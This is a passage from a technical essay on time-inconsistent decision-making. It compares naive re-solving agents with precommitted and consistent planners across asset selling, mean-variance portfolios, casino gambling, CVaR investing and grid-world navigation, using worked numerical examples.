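The owner's behaviour depends on γ = 2μ/σ². If μ is zero or negative, the owner sells at once. If γ is at least 1, the price is certain to reach any level, so waiting for a higher one raises the mean without adding variance. The owner then never sells, which reverses no earlier plan because no finite sale price was ever optimal. The owner departs from earlier plans only when γ is between 0 and 1. At a volatility of 20%, that means expected growth between 0 and 2% a year, a narrow range that excludes the risky asset in the standard example.

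Within that range the expected price grows without limit, yet the price itself tends to zero in almost every run, because a few extremely high paths account for the average. To receive anything, the owner must sell at some point. From a current price x, the best plan is to sell when the price first reaches b, where

((1 + γ)/γ) b − 2x^(1−γ) b^γ = 1/c.

The price eventually reaches b with probability (x/b)^(1−γ). *When to Sell an Asset?* (2026) reports a 2019 result by Leung and Wang that an agent with an expected-utility criterion, by contrast, sells at a constant barrier that depends on the utility function.

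Let γ = 1/2 (growth of 1% a year at 20% volatility) and c = 1. At a price of 0.5, the owner plans to sell at 0.74. When the price reaches 0.74, the owner plans to sell at 0.87, and at 0.87 the planned sale price rises to 0.93. If the price instead falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the planned sale price drops to 0.59. The planned sale price stays above the current price until both equal γ/(c(1 − γ)), which is 1 here. The owner sells only at that price, which is higher than the sale price in any earlier plan.

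From 0.5, the plan scored 0.53, but the actual behaviour scores 0.50, the same as selling immediately. Pedersen and Peskir show that for γ above 1/2 the actual behaviour scores less than an immediate sale. With γ = 0.7, c = 1 and a starting price of 1, for example, the plan scores 1.10 and the actual behaviour 0.86. The owner does not notice because it compares selling now with its best current plan, which is always better until the final threshold, and never with what it will actually do.

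### Later, never or sooner

Pedersen and Peskir also solve two versions with a constraint in place of the penalty. In one, the owner maximises the expected sale price subject to a cap on its variance. In the other, the owner minimises the variance subject to a minimum expected sale price. With γ = 1/2 and a starting price of 0.5, their formulas give the following:

| Objective | Planned sale price | Chance of reaching it | Actual sale price | Chance of reaching it |
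|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty, c = 1 | 0.74 | 82% | 1 | 71% |
| Variance of at most 0.25 | 1.07 | 68% | never sells | none |
| Expected sale price of at least 1 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 71% |

The variance cap makes the owner keep postponing the sale. Selling immediately has no variance, so at any price, even after a collapse, the owner can raise the expected sale price and stay within the cap by waiting for a higher price. At a price of 0.01, the best plan is to sell at 1.94. The price has only about a 7% chance of reaching that level, which is small enough to keep the variance within the cap. The owner always has a definite sale price in mind but never sells, and the asset becomes worthless in almost every run.

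Requiring a minimum expected sale price has the opposite effect. At a starting price of 0.5, the owner plans to sell at 2, because a 50% chance of receiving 2 gives the required average of 1. When the price reaches 1, selling immediately meets the requirement with no variance, so the owner sells then instead of waiting for 2. This behaviour misses the requirement as measured from the start, because a 71% chance of receiving 1 has an expected value of only 0.71.

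A deadline limits the postponement. Johnson, Pedersen and Peskir (2024) solve the penalty version for an owner who must sell by a fixed date in *The Optimal Mean-Variance Selling Problem with Finite Horizon*. Each plan's threshold depends on the date and price at which the owner made the plan, but the threshold at which the re-solving owner actually sells depends only on the date, as the limiting risky share does for Chen and Zhou's investor. This selling threshold falls over time. With γ = 1/2 and c = 1, it starts below 1 and reaches 0.25 at the deadline, when the owner must sell at any price.

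### A plan that alternates

In the loop, the plan for the next visit to B was always the same, but Bayraktar and colleagues give an example in which the plan alternates. The owner in their example maximises the mean sale price minus its standard deviation. Bayraktar and colleagues prefer this penalty to variance because it is in the same unit as the mean. The price can be 0, 1, 3, 6 or 10, and it stops changing once it reaches 0, 3 or 10. From 1 it moves to 3 with probability 0.4, and to 0, 6 or 10 with probability 0.2 each. From 6 it rises to 10 with probability 0.8 and falls to 1 with probability 0.2.

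| Current price | Sell now | Wait, sell if the price reaches 6 | Wait, never sell at 1 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.018 | 0.969 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.177 | 6.307 |

When the price is 1, the best plan is to wait and sell at 6. When the price reaches 6, the best plan is to hold the asset until the price settles at 0, 3 or 10. If the price falls back to 1, the owner again plans to sell at 6, but drops that plan if the price returns to 6. The owner keeps switching plans for as long as the price moves between these two levels.

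None of this is visible in the owner's trades, because the owner never sells at either price. This behaviour scores 0.969 when evaluated from a price of 1, so the owner would have done better to sell immediately.

Bayraktar and colleagues use the example to show that a consistent planner may have no rule to follow. There are four possible rules for the prices 1 and 6, and each gives the owner a reason to depart from it:

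- If it expects to sell at both prices, it prefers to wait at 1, which scores 1.018.
- If it expects to sell only at 6, it prefers to wait when the price is 6, which scores 6.177.
- If it expects to sell at neither, it prefers to sell at 1, because waiting scores 0.969.
- If it expects to sell only at 1, it prefers to sell at 6, because waiting scores 4.6.

This affects whether a naive agent could learn to plan consistently by observing its own behaviour. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, study an agent that repeats the same stopping problem. In each new round, it assumes that its later selves will do what it observed itself doing at each date and price in the previous round. They prove that in a T-period binomial tree, where the state moves up or down at each date, the naive strategy becomes the consistent planner's after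 at most T − 1 rounds. At the last date the agent has no later behaviour to mispredict, and each round corrects its expectations for at least one more date, working backwards.

The price example has no last date. Under the same procedure, the owner begins by selling at neither price. After one round it sells only at 1, after two rounds at both prices, after three only at 6, and after four at neither again. Its behaviour never settles, because each time it correctly observes what it does, it changes what it does. In the loop, the process settles after one round, with the agent still going back on every visit but now expecting to.

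Letting the owner decide by a coin toss does not help, because the toss itself adds variance. But Bayraktar and colleagues prove that a consistent rule always exists if the owner can sell the asset in parts. In the example there is exactly one such rule, under which the owner sells a fraction of what it still holds whenever the price is 1 or 6.

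## Raising the stakes after losses

Of the three mean-variance formulations, only the fixed money target makes a naive agent increase its exposure after a loss. The target L stays the same, so after a loss the agent has more to earn in less time. A precommitted agent that starts from the same problem also increases its exposure after a loss, but the increase per unit lost stays constant until the deadline. The naive agent's increase per unit lost is larger from the start and grows without limit as the deadline approaches.

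### The exposure under a fixed target

Every newly solved plan has the form given earlier. With wealth x and τ years left, the exposure is (m/s²)(G exp(−rτ) − x), where G is a constant above the planned mean. The gap, G exp(−rτ) − x, is the extra money the agent would need today to reach G by riskless lending. This exposure earns an expected excess return of q times the gap each year, where q = m²/s². In present value the gap therefore shrinks on average by 9% a year, and the plan is expected to close a fraction 1 − exp(−qτ) of it over the remaining τ years.

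An agent that solves again needs to gain L exp(−rτ) − x on average, which is its shortfall. It chooses G so that the part of the gap it expects to close equals this shortfall. The gap to G is then the shortfall divided by 1 − exp(−qτ), and the exposure is

(m/s²)(L exp(−rτ) − x)/(1 − exp(−qτ)).

Chen and Zhou give the precommitted policy for a general target, and it leads to the same expression when the current date and wealth replace the starting ones. In the standard example, with L = 1.95, the formula gives:

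| | Start, wealth 1 | Year 5, wealth 0.7 | Year 9, wealth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | 0.60 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| Part of the gap to G that the new plan expects to close | 59% | 36% | 9% |
| G in the new plan | 2.5 | 4.0 | 11.8 |
| Exposure under the original plan | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Exposure after re-solving | 1.5 | 4.4 | 15.9 |
| Chance of ending in debt under the new plan | 1.6% | 9% | 23% |

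At year nine, the agent invests as if it were trying to turn 1 into 11.8 within a year, because only a target that high gives an expected result of 1.95. The shortfall is smaller than in the year-five case, but the exposure is more than three times as large. The equivalent coefficient in the constant-risk-aversion problem has fallen from 2 at the start to 0.48 in the year-five case and 0.10 in the year-nine case. Someone who estimated the agent's risk aversion from its trades would conclude that it had changed, even though the agent has followed the same instruction throughout.

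Each unit of wealth lost raises the precommitted agent's exposure by 1.5 at any date. It raises the naive agent's exposure by 2.5 at the start, 4.1 at year five and 17.4 at year nine. The objective therefore causes some of the escalation, since the precommitted agent also raises its exposure after losses. Re-solving causes the rest, because the new plan can no longer offset a bad state with good ones.

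For an agent to raise its exposure after losses, its target also has to be a fixed sum. Chen and Zhou consider an investor who instead always aims for a fixed annual growth rate from current wealth. At 6.7% a year, this investor starts with the same target of 1.95 and the same exposure of 1.5. But if its wealth is 0.7 at year five, it aims for only 0.98 and holds an exposure of 0.76, while the agent that still aims for 1.95 holds 4.4.

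A deadline can raise the stakes even without losses. Suppose the agent maximises its expected final wealth subject to a cap on variance, set at 0.365, the variance of the starting plan, and applies the full cap again whenever it re-solves. Its exposure is 1.5 at the start, 1.7 at year five, 3.2 at year nine and 10.5 with a month to go, whatever its wealth. Exposure rises because each new plan may use the entire variance allowance over a shorter period. Every plan respects the cap, but the variance of final wealth, measured from the start, has no upper limit. With a fixed money target, the effect of the deadline is multiplied by the shortfall, so an unlucky agent ends up with the enormous position.

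### Reaching the target through unlimited debt

An agent that re-solves continuously and can borrow without limit will reach its target with probability one. Pedersen and Peskir recall this result from their earlier work in *Constrained Dynamic Optimality and Binomial Terminal Wealth* (2018), assuming a risky asset whose price follows a geometric Brownian motion and a constant riskless rate. Wealth hits the target exactly at the deadline, but before then it can fall below zero by any amount.

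The agent never overshoots, because its exposure shrinks to zero as the shortfall does. What remains to explain is why the shortfall disappears. Since exposure is proportional to the shortfall, market movements change the shortfall by a percentage, and the volatility of these percentage changes is

(m/s)/(1 − exp(−qτ)).

In the example this is 51% a year at the start, 83% at year five and 349% at year nine, and it grows without limit after that. With fluctuations this large and no upward trend, the shortfall tends to zero in almost every run, as the asset price did in the selling problem. A shrinking shortfall benefits the agent, whereas the falling price ruined the asset's owner.

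Most runs look uneventful. By year five, median wealth is 1.67, close to the 1.77 that would grow to 1.95 without further risk, and median exposure has fallen from 1.5 to about 0.4. Wealth is below 0.7 in about 4% of runs and below zero in about 2%. These rare runs become more extreme as the deadline nears. One year before the deadline, the median shortfall is less than 0.0001, but the standard deviation of wealth is about 26 times the starting wealth. A supervisor who watched a few runs would probably see an agent make good progress and then reduce its risk.

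No plan with limited debt could produce this result. In *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection with Constraints on Wealth and Portfolio* (2015), an investor who is not allowed to go bankrupt can obtain any non-negative final payoff whose cost at market prices equals the starting wealth. A certain 1.95 in ten years costs 1.60 today at the riskless rate, but the agent has only 1 and makes up the difference with unlimited credit.

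The agent never plans to get 1.95 for certain either. The year-nine plan in the table has a 23% chance of ending in debt, and the agent adopts it because no other plan with the same mean has a lower variance. Chen and Zhou impose the usual condition that a portfolio's total squared exposure must have a finite expectation. Each of the agent's plans meets this condition, but the strategy made up of their first steps does not, so re-solving leads the agent to follow a strategy it was not allowed to choose.

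This strategy resembles the doubling betting system. A gambler stakes 1 on a fair coin, doubles the stake after every loss and stops at the first win, which always leaves a net gain of 1. The gain is certain if rounds and credit are unlimited. If the gambler can play at most n rounds, there is a 1/2ⁿ probability of losing 2ⁿ − 1, so the average gain is zero however large n is. Continuous trading allows unlimited rounds because there is always time for another trade before the deadline.

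The target agent differs from the doubling gambler in two ways. The gambler knows that the next stake will recover all past losses if it wins, while the agent recalculates its stake at each step, and past losses affect that calculation only through current wealth. The agent also needs a favourable bet. If the risky asset earned no excess return, no plan could have an expected result above 1.22, and the agent would have no solution to carry out.

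### What a floor changes

A lender would normally stop the agent long before its debts became unlimited. Pedersen and Peskir therefore add the condition that wealth must never fall below g exp(−rτ), the amount that grows to a chosen minimum g by the deadline. They prove that final wealth is then either L or g.

The original plan allowed a gradual range of results, but re-optimising leaves the agent at either the target or the floor. Close to the deadline, an agent with any shortfall wants an exposure that is very large relative to that shortfall, so its wealth soon reaches one of the two. Once at the floor, the agent must hold only the riskless asset, because any exposure could take its wealth below the floor.

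In the standard example with a floor of g = 0, we can find limits for the probability of success without solving for the whole strategy. The agent always holds a positive amount of an asset with a positive excess return, so its average final wealth must exceed the 1.22 it could get by lending. Success pays 1.95 and failure pays nothing, so the probability of success must be above 1.22/1.95, or 63%. The upper limit is the highest probability with which any strategy that avoids debt can turn 1 into 1.95 in this market. That is the standard normal probability of a value below 0.32 + 0.3 × √10 = 1.27, or 90%.

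The agent's average final wealth is therefore between 1.22 and 1.75, although every plan it made had an expected final wealth of at least 1.95. It loses everything in at least one run in ten. A precommitted agent with the same ban on debt does achieve its mean of 1.95, because it chooses one payoff that satisfies both the requirement and the budget equation and keeps to it.

Pedersen and Peskir conclude that the re-solving strategy outperforms the precommitted one in this problem. It cannot do so under the starting objective, because its average is at most 1.75 and the objective requires 1.95. Their conclusion depends on assessing the agent from its later positions. A naive agent tends to do well when assessed this way, since no variance remains at the deadline.

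### Discrete trading, leverage limits and price jumps

Suppose the agent can trade only once a month and has one month left. The risky asset earns an average of 0.5% a month above the riskless rate, so the agent needs an exposure of 200 times its shortfall to make up the shortfall on average. The asset's monthly volatility is about 5.8%, so the standard deviation of the result is 11.5 times the shortfall. The agent is about as likely to end below the target as above it.

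The agent has usually passed the target before then. Suppose that L is a minimum, so the agent lends everything at the riskless rate once it passes L, and that monthly returns are normally distributed and credit is unlimited. An agent with a shortfall of any size one year before the deadline then misses the target in about 0.7% of runs, close to the 1/128 chance that a gambler who doubles the stake after each loss loses seven times in a row. The gambler would be down 127 times the first stake, but the agent's average final shortfall in the failed runs is more than ten thousand times its shortfall a year earlier. With discrete trading, the agent is no longer certain to reach the target, but it still raises the stakes after losses.

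A leverage limit stops the escalation. If the risky share can be at most k, the highest expected final wealth the agent can plan for is x exp((r + km)τ). At the start, the agent could meet its requirement of an expected 1.95 with a risky share of 78%, without borrowing. It would need a share of 308% if its wealth were 0.7 at year five, and 1,081% if its wealth were 1 at year nine. An agent limited to 200% has no plan that meets the requirement in either case.

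The designer then has to specify what the agent does when its problem has no solution. The obvious fallback is the permitted plan with the highest expected result, which means holding the maximum share. At year five that is an exposure of 1.4, below both the 4.4 the agent would choose without the limit and the 2.3 of its original plan. If it loses more, it has to sell, because the limit is a multiple of its wealth. The money at risk now falls after losses, although the agent is still taking all the risk it is allowed.

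The main danger of price jumps is that they can push an agent's wealth below its floor. With continuous prices, an agent can always reduce its exposure in time as its wealth approaches the floor. A sudden fall of 10% bankrupts any agent that holds more than ten times its wealth in the risky asset. The agent with wealth of 1 at year nine and no floor would drop to −0.59, and re-solving would then raise its exposure from 15.9 to about 44. It could still recover with unlimited credit and continuous trading after the jump, but a floor would rule this out because the fall would already have breached it.

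### The casino gambler

Naive agents can also chase losses without having a target. In Nicholas Barberis's 2012 model of casino gambling, which Chen and Zhou summarise, a gambler plans to keep playing as long as possible while winning and to stop if losses accumulate, but he instead plays on while losing and leaves once he has gained something. Barberis's gambler follows cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. The theory treats outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point and replaces probabilities with decision weights that exaggerate small chances of extreme results.

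A version with five rounds is small enough to solve by hand. In each round the gambler can stake 1 on a fair coin or leave. A total gain of x is worth x^0.95, and a total loss of x counts as −1.5x^0.95. The weighting function is

w(p) = √p/(√p + √(1 − p))².

The weighting applies to the chance of winning at least a given amount and to the chance of losing at least a given amount. The 1/32 chance of winning all five rounds gets a weight of 0.13, about four times its probability, while an even chance gets only 0.35.

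| Gambler | When behind | When ahead | Score from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | leaves at once | plays to the end | 0.34 |
| Naive | plays to the end | leaves after the third round | −0.71 |
| Consistent planner | does not enter | does not enter | 0 |

Here all gamblers compare plans that depend only on the round and the total won or lost so far. At the start, the best plan is to leave as soon as the gambler is not ahead, which limits the loss to 1 and keeps the small, overweighted chance of winning 5. After the naive gambler loses the first round, leaving scores −1.5, whereas a new plan to stop when he is down 2 scores −0.68. He therefore continues under the new plan, which he will also abandon.

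After three rounds, a gambler who is ahead has too little time left to build another long shot. The remaining bets are close to even chances, and the weight of 0.35 now makes him give the larger gain too little weight, so he stops. A gambler who is behind plays on because he gives the larger loss too little weight.

All three gamblers have the same preferences, so the differences between them must come from how they treat their later choices. The naive gambler enters because he expects to leave if he falls behind. The consistent planner works backwards and finds that he would leave after the first round whether he won or lost. Entering would therefore amount to a single even bet, which scores −0.18, so he stays out. Naivety explains both why the first of these gamblers enters and why he breaks his loss limit.

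Naivety explains only part of the play while losing. It gets the gambler into a losing position, but the objective makes him want to continue once he is there. A consistent planner placed in the casino two down after two rounds would also continue, because the weighting makes the remaining bets attractive to anyone who is behind.

*A Casino Gambling Model Under Cumulative Prospect Theory*, a later paper by Hu, Obłój and Zhou, confirms Barberis's conclusions for horizons much longer than five rounds. It also allows gamblers to randomise their decisions and finds that naive gamblers very commonly never stop at a loss. Chen and Zhou report that Hu, Obłój and Zhou prove that a naive gambler stops no earlier than a consistent planner.

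In their 2015 paper *Until the Bitter End*, Sebastian Ebert and Philipp Strack reach a more extreme conclusion. They argue that a naive gambler with these preferences can always find an attractive plan that risks a small further loss for a small chance of a large gain. In the casino above, but with no limit on rounds, the gambler could plan to leave when he is one down or nine up. This plan has a 10% chance of winning 9 and scores 0.70. Once he is one down, a similar plan from there again beats leaving. He keeps playing as long as such plans are available, even though each one has a strict loss limit.

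The plan need not contain a loss limit, however. *Optimal Exit Time from Casino Gambling* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2019) studies precommitted gamblers who face no fixed end date. Depending on the gambler's preferences, the best plan approaches one that stops at a loss, one that stops at a gain or one that never stops. A gambler who planned from the beginning to stop only at a gain is still following the plan when he plays on through losses. We therefore cannot attribute loss chasing to naivety unless we know what the gambler intended.

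Naivety also isn't enough to produce the behaviour. A naive agent that maximises CVaR with α below 1, or the mean minus a variance penalty, would choose to leave a fair casino at every decision, because betting adds risk without raising the mean. An agent that had to reach a fixed average wealth above its current wealth would have no feasible plan, because no betting system raises the average result of fair bets. Barberis's gambler plays even without favourable odds because he overweights the small chance of a large win.

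## Retreating after gains or losses

An agent with a fixed money target responds to a loss by taking more risk than it planned. Under other static objectives, an agent that re-solves can take less risk than it planned, after a loss in some problems and after a gain in others. Whether this counts as a retreat depends on whether we measure its exposure in money, as a share of its wealth, or against what its earlier plan specified for that date and wealth. For example, if an agent with wealth of 2 and an exposure of 1 loses half its wealth and cuts its exposure to 0.8, it has less money at risk, but its risky share rises from 50% to 80%.

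### Giving up a bet after a gain

Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, study an investor with two periods and two assets. The safe asset returns nothing. In each period the risky asset either gains 100% or loses 50%, with equal probability. The investor starts with wealth 1, cannot borrow or sell short, and maximises

½E(X) + ½CVaR(X), with α = 0.05,

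where X is final wealth. The tree has four equally likely paths. Each has a probability of 25%, which is more than the 5% tail, so the CVaR is simply the lowest final wealth.

Moving one unit of money into the risky asset for a single period adds 0.25 to expected wealth and takes 0.5 from wealth after a fall. With equal weights the score changes by 0.125 − 0.25, so an investor with only one period left holds the safe asset. With two periods left, the best plan starts with half the wealth in the risky asset:

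| After the first period | Wealth | Planned exposure | Final wealth under the plan | Exposure after re-solving | Final wealth after re-solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 or 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Loss | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

After a gain, the investor plans to bet everything. If the bet fails, the investor ends with 0.75, the same as if the first period had gone badly. The bet therefore leaves the lowest final wealth unchanged, and it raises expected wealth after a gain from 1.5 to 1.875. As Rudloff and colleagues explain, the investor can choose whatever has the highest expected return after a gain, because the worst case lies on the other branch. The plan is thus risk-neutral after a gain, even though the investor is risk-averse.

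After a gain, the investor re-solves the problem without counting the loss branch. Holding only the safe asset now scores 1.5, while betting everything scores ½ × 1.875 + ½ × 0.75, or about 1.31. The investor's stake has doubled to 1, and the original plan was to add another 0.5, but the investor sells the whole stake instead. This is a retreat whether the stake is measured in money, as a share of wealth or against the plan. After a loss, re-solving gives the same answer as the plan.

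The initial investment makes sense only if the investor also makes the later bet. Each unit staked in the first period raises wealth by 1 after a gain and lowers it by 0.5 after a loss. For each of those units, the investor can therefore stake three units after a gain without a second-period fall taking its wealth below the level it reaches after a first-period loss. With an initial stake of 0.5, this limit equals its entire wealth of 1.5. A larger first stake would raise the limit above its wealth, and it cannot borrow to stake more. The naive investor takes the first-period risk so that it can make the later bet, but then declines that bet. Under its initial objective, it would have done better by never investing.

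A consistent planner foresees that it will sell after a gain, so it keeps everything in the safe asset from the start. Rudloff and colleagues find the same behaviour when they replace the objective with a nested version, which applies the equal weighting of mean and CVaR one period at a time.

They also discuss a principle from a 2009 paper by Alexander Shapiro that decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. The planned bet violates this principle and the sale satisfies it. But an investor that intends to follow the principle after a gain has no reason to invest in the first period. The naive investor has already invested by the time the principle applies.

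### How the weight on CVaR changes the direction

A pure CVaR agent can become bolder than its plan after good luck. This investor retreats instead because its objective includes the mean. In a state that contains none of the original tail, a plan based on CVaR alone treats all outcomes above the threshold as equally good. The investor's plan still counts expected wealth there, so it favours the bet. Re-solving restores the full weight on the worst outcome, so the investor gives up the bet. An investor that scored CVaR alone would hold the safe asset throughout this tree and have no bet to give up.

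Solving the tree for other weights on CVaR, with the remaining weight on the mean, gives the following:

| Weight on CVaR | Initial stake | After a gain: plan, then actual choice | After a loss: plan, then actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | everything | risky, risky | risky, risky |
| 0.20 to 0.33 | everything | risky, risky | safe, **risky** |
| 0.33 to 0.43 | everything | risky, **safe** | safe, safe |
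| 0.43 to 0.56 | half | risky, **safe** | safe, safe |
| Above 0.56 | nothing | safe, safe | safe, safe |

With a weight of 0.3 on CVaR, the investor puts everything into the risky asset and plans to stop if it loses. After a loss, however, it puts its remaining 0.5 into the risky asset again. Changing only the weight on CVaR can therefore make the investor retreat after a gain or refuse to retreat after a loss on the same tree.

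The plan differs between the two states because only the state after a loss contains the worst outcome. Seen from the start, a unit staked after a loss adds 0.125 to expected wealth, since that state has a probability of one half, but lowers the worst outcome by the full 0.5. The investor therefore plans to stop after a loss if the weight on CVaR is above 0.2. A unit staked after a gain does not lower the worst outcome until the worst outcomes of the two branches are equal. On arrival in either state, however, the investor calculates that a unit staked adds 0.25 to expected wealth and lowers the worst outcome by 0.5, and so bets in both states if the weight on CVaR is below one third. In this tree, re-solving leads to more risk than planned after a loss or less risk than planned after a gain, but never both at the same weight.

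The table also shows that the reversal does not depend on a tie. At equal weights, the failed bet ends at exactly the floor that the loss branch sets. At a weight of 0.4, the investor stakes everything, and the lowest outcome is 1 after a gain and 0.5 after a loss, yet the investor still abandons its bet after a gain.

### Turning back on the way to a goal

Agents moving around a grid world, or simulated board, can retreat even though no money is at stake. Gagne and Dayan built one for *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, with a goal worth 3, an exit where the agent can quit for −2, and a lava pit worth −15. The agent starts in the upper left corner and chooses at each step to move right or left. A move right fails 8% of the time and a move left 4% of the time, and each failure takes the agent down a square instead.

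With α = 0.18, an agent that applies the same tail share at every step heads for the goal but turns back towards the exit after a failed move knocks it down, while the precommitted agent keeps heading for the goal.

We can reproduce this with just two squares, one above the other. From either square, a successful move right reaches the goal and a successful move left reaches the exit. A failed move takes the agent from the upper square to the lower one, or from the lower square into the lava.

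| Moment of evaluation | Go right, and keep going right if knocked down | Go right, but turn back if knocked down |
|---|---|---|
| Upper square | 2.36 | 0.55 |
| Lower square | −5.00 | −4.89 |

From the upper square, a plan to continue after a failure leads to the lava in only 0.64% of runs. The rest of the worst 18% of runs reach the goal, so the threshold is 3. After a failure, turning back almost certainly falls 5 short of this threshold, whereas continuing falls 18 short with a probability of 8%. On average, turning back falls short by 5.52 and continuing by 1.44, so the plan is to continue. In the lower square, a naive agent chooses its threshold again. The best threshold for turning back is now −2, and turning back scores slightly better, though an agent with α above 0.184 would continue.

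The simulated agent is a consistent planner by the definitions used here, rather than a naive one. It picks each move by the CVaR with α = 0.18, but it calculates backwards from the end and values each square by the move it will actually make there, so it sets out knowing that it will turn back after a failure. In the two-square version, the naive agent makes the same moves, because heading for the goal is still better than quitting even with a planned score of only 0.55. The two agents differ in their expectations, as the naive agent leaves the upper square expecting a plan worth 2.36.

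Gagne and Dayan also varied α. Every agent heads for the goal when α is high and for the exit when it is low. In all three squares they compared, the precommitted agent heads for the goal at much lower values of α than an agent that keeps α fixed. A very cautious agent heads for the exit from the start, so it never advances and then retreats. In 20,000 simulated runs for each type of agent, the agent always made the same move in a given square, however many steps it had taken. Any retreat therefore depends on the agent's position, since the lava is a more immediate risk from one square lower.

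### Growing more cautious after good luck

Gagne and Dayan later used a different board, with the start in the lower left corner, the goal on the right and a lava pit along the bottom row. The direct route passes close to the lava, so cautious agents make a detour. An agent using nested CVaR goes straight to the top, crosses the board and comes down near the goal. The precommitted agent takes a riskier route at first but stays further from the lava towards the end. Surviving the early steps lowers its tail share, the inverted "house money" effect described earlier. The agent with a fixed tail share is less cautious than the nested one and does not become more cautious near the end.

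On this board, the agent that grows more cautious is the one that keeps to its original plan. Growing caution after good luck therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent has departed from its plan, and an agent may have done so even if its level of caution stays the same. The agents' routes alone don't show it either, because they diverge from the start and expose the agents to different dangers later. A cleaner test would place a fixed-α agent and a precommitted agent in the same square, after the same history, and compare their next moves.

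Both boards fit the earlier rule that resetting α makes an agent more cautious than a precommitted one after bad luck and less cautious after good luck.

### Constant risk aversion

A mean-variance agent with constant risk aversion shows neither of these responses in money. Its newly solved plan has the usual exposure of (m/s²)(G exp(−rτ) − x), but G is no longer the constant from the start. With wealth x and τ years left, it is

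G = x exp(rτ) + exp(qτ)/a.

Discounting G to today gives x + exp((q − r)τ)/a. Subtracting x leaves an exposure of

(m/(as²)) exp((q − r)τ),

which doesn't contain wealth at all. A richer agent aims for a higher G, and the two effects cancel exactly.

This exposure changes only with time. In the standard example, it falls over the years because q = 9% is greater than r = 2%. If the excess return were 2% a year, q would be 1% and the exposure would slowly rise.

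Current wealth also cancels out of the first action of a newly solved plan when the investor trades at fixed dates rather than continuously. This follows from the formulas for the original and re-solved plans in *Time Consistent Behavioral Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2014), which allow any number of risky assets. The formulas assume that returns are independent from one period to the next, but they don't require a particular distribution.

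Compared with the original plan, the agent nevertheless responds to gains and losses. The original plan raises exposure by 1.5 for each unit of wealth lost, and the re-solving agent leaves this increase out. Cui and colleagues recall an earlier result that puts the difference in terms of risk aversion. For every date and wealth there is exactly one coefficient with which a re-solving agent would choose what the original plan specified. At year five in the standard example, this coefficient is

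1.42/(2.22 − x).

To follow its starting plan, the agent would need a risk aversion a of 0.93 at a wealth of 0.7, 2 at the average planned wealth of 1.51, and 6.5 at a wealth of 2. It would have to become more tolerant of risk after losses and much less tolerant after gains. Because it keeps a at 2, it is too cautious after losses and too bold after gains.

In the same formula, the required coefficient is negative when wealth is above 2.22. An agent that trades continuously under the original plan never reaches that level, because its exposure shrinks to zero on the way, but one that trades only at intervals can pass it in one very good period. The original plan then sells the risky asset short, a bet that loses money on average and brings wealth back towards G. Cui and colleagues call such behaviour irrational. The re-solving agent avoids it, since it still holds 1.06.

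### Risk aversion divided by wealth

An agent that uses a/x instead of a multiplies the same factor by its wealth:

(m/(as²)) exp((q − r)τ) x.

The agent's risky share equals the factor, which is 106% at year five regardless of its wealth. An agent that has lost half its wealth holds half as much of the risky asset as it would have without the loss, so it also gains half as much from any recovery.

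This rule makes sense only while wealth is positive. When the agent re-solves continuously, its gains and losses are proportional to its wealth, so its wealth cannot reach zero. Cui and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed when trading takes place at intervals. In the standard example, an agent that re-solves once a year and follows its latest plan in between has about a 0.3% chance of being in debt at its first review. If it is in debt, its coefficient a/x is negative, so its objective increases with variance as well as with the mean, and no finite exposure is optimal.

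When x is negative, the formula returns a moderate short position, which looks like extreme caution, so a program that only evaluates the formula would not reveal the problem. With one period left, this position is the worst choice by the agent's own objective, because with a negative coefficient the formula gives the position that minimises the objective instead of maximising it. A designer who uses this rule therefore has to decide separately what the agent should do when it is in debt.

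Both of these responses to wealth come from the objective, while the naive agent's failure to foresee its later choices raises the level of exposure. With constant a, a consistent planner also holds an exposure that does not depend on wealth, though a smaller one. For risk aversion divided by wealth, Chen and Zhou compare the naive agent with two versions of the consistent planner from the literature. Both versions hold a share that depends only on time and is below the naive agent's at every date before the last. In the standard example, one of Chen and Zhou's formulas gives a consistent planner a share of 82% at the start, against 151% for the naive agent, and both end at 75%.

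### The same gain or loss under each formulation

The table gives the exposure at year five in the standard example, with the risky share in brackets. Using a single date removes the effect of time from the comparison. The middle column is the average wealth at that date under the original plan.

| Rule | Wealth 0.7 | Wealth 1.51 | Wealth 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, kept | 2.28 (325%) | 1.06 (71%) | 0.33 (16%) |
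| Re-solved, constant a | 1.06 (152%) | 1.06 (71%) | 1.06 (53%) |
| Re-solved, a divided by wealth | 0.75 (106%) | 1.61 (106%) | 2.13 (106%) |
| Re-solved, fixed target | 4.41 (630%) | 1.06 (71%) | 0 (0%) |

The fixed-target row follows from the formula for the shortfall. If the target is a minimum, an agent with a wealth of 2.0 does not need to take any risk, since 1.77 invested at the riskless rate would grow to 1.95. If the agent had to hit an expected 1.95 exactly, it would sell short nearly 1 of the risky asset to get rid of its surplus. This surplus can arise only if the agent trades at intervals rather than re-solving continuously.

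Relative to the original plan, the agents with constant a and with a divided by wealth both retreat after a loss and advance after a gain. In money, only the agent that divides a by wealth retreats after a loss. As a share of wealth, neither retreats after a loss, and the share of the agent with constant a more than doubles from the middle column to the left one. The fixed-target agent advances after a loss and retreats after a gain by every measure.

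Besides the house-money effect, Cui and colleagues describe another pattern from behavioural finance, the break-even effect, which means taking greater risk after losses. The fixed-target agent shows a break-even effect. The agent that divides by wealth shows a house-money effect when risk is measured in money, but no effect when it is measured as a share of wealth. The agent with constant a shows no effect in money but a break-even effect as a share of wealth. These labels are therefore of little use in describing an agent unless the measure of risk is also given.

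Such patterns can also come from the agent's preferences. Cui and colleagues propose a mean-variance investor whose risk aversion falls the further its wealth moves above or below a discounted target. At the target, the investor holds only the riskless asset. They solve this model for a consistent planner, so an investor may take more risk after large gains or losses without abandoning a plan.

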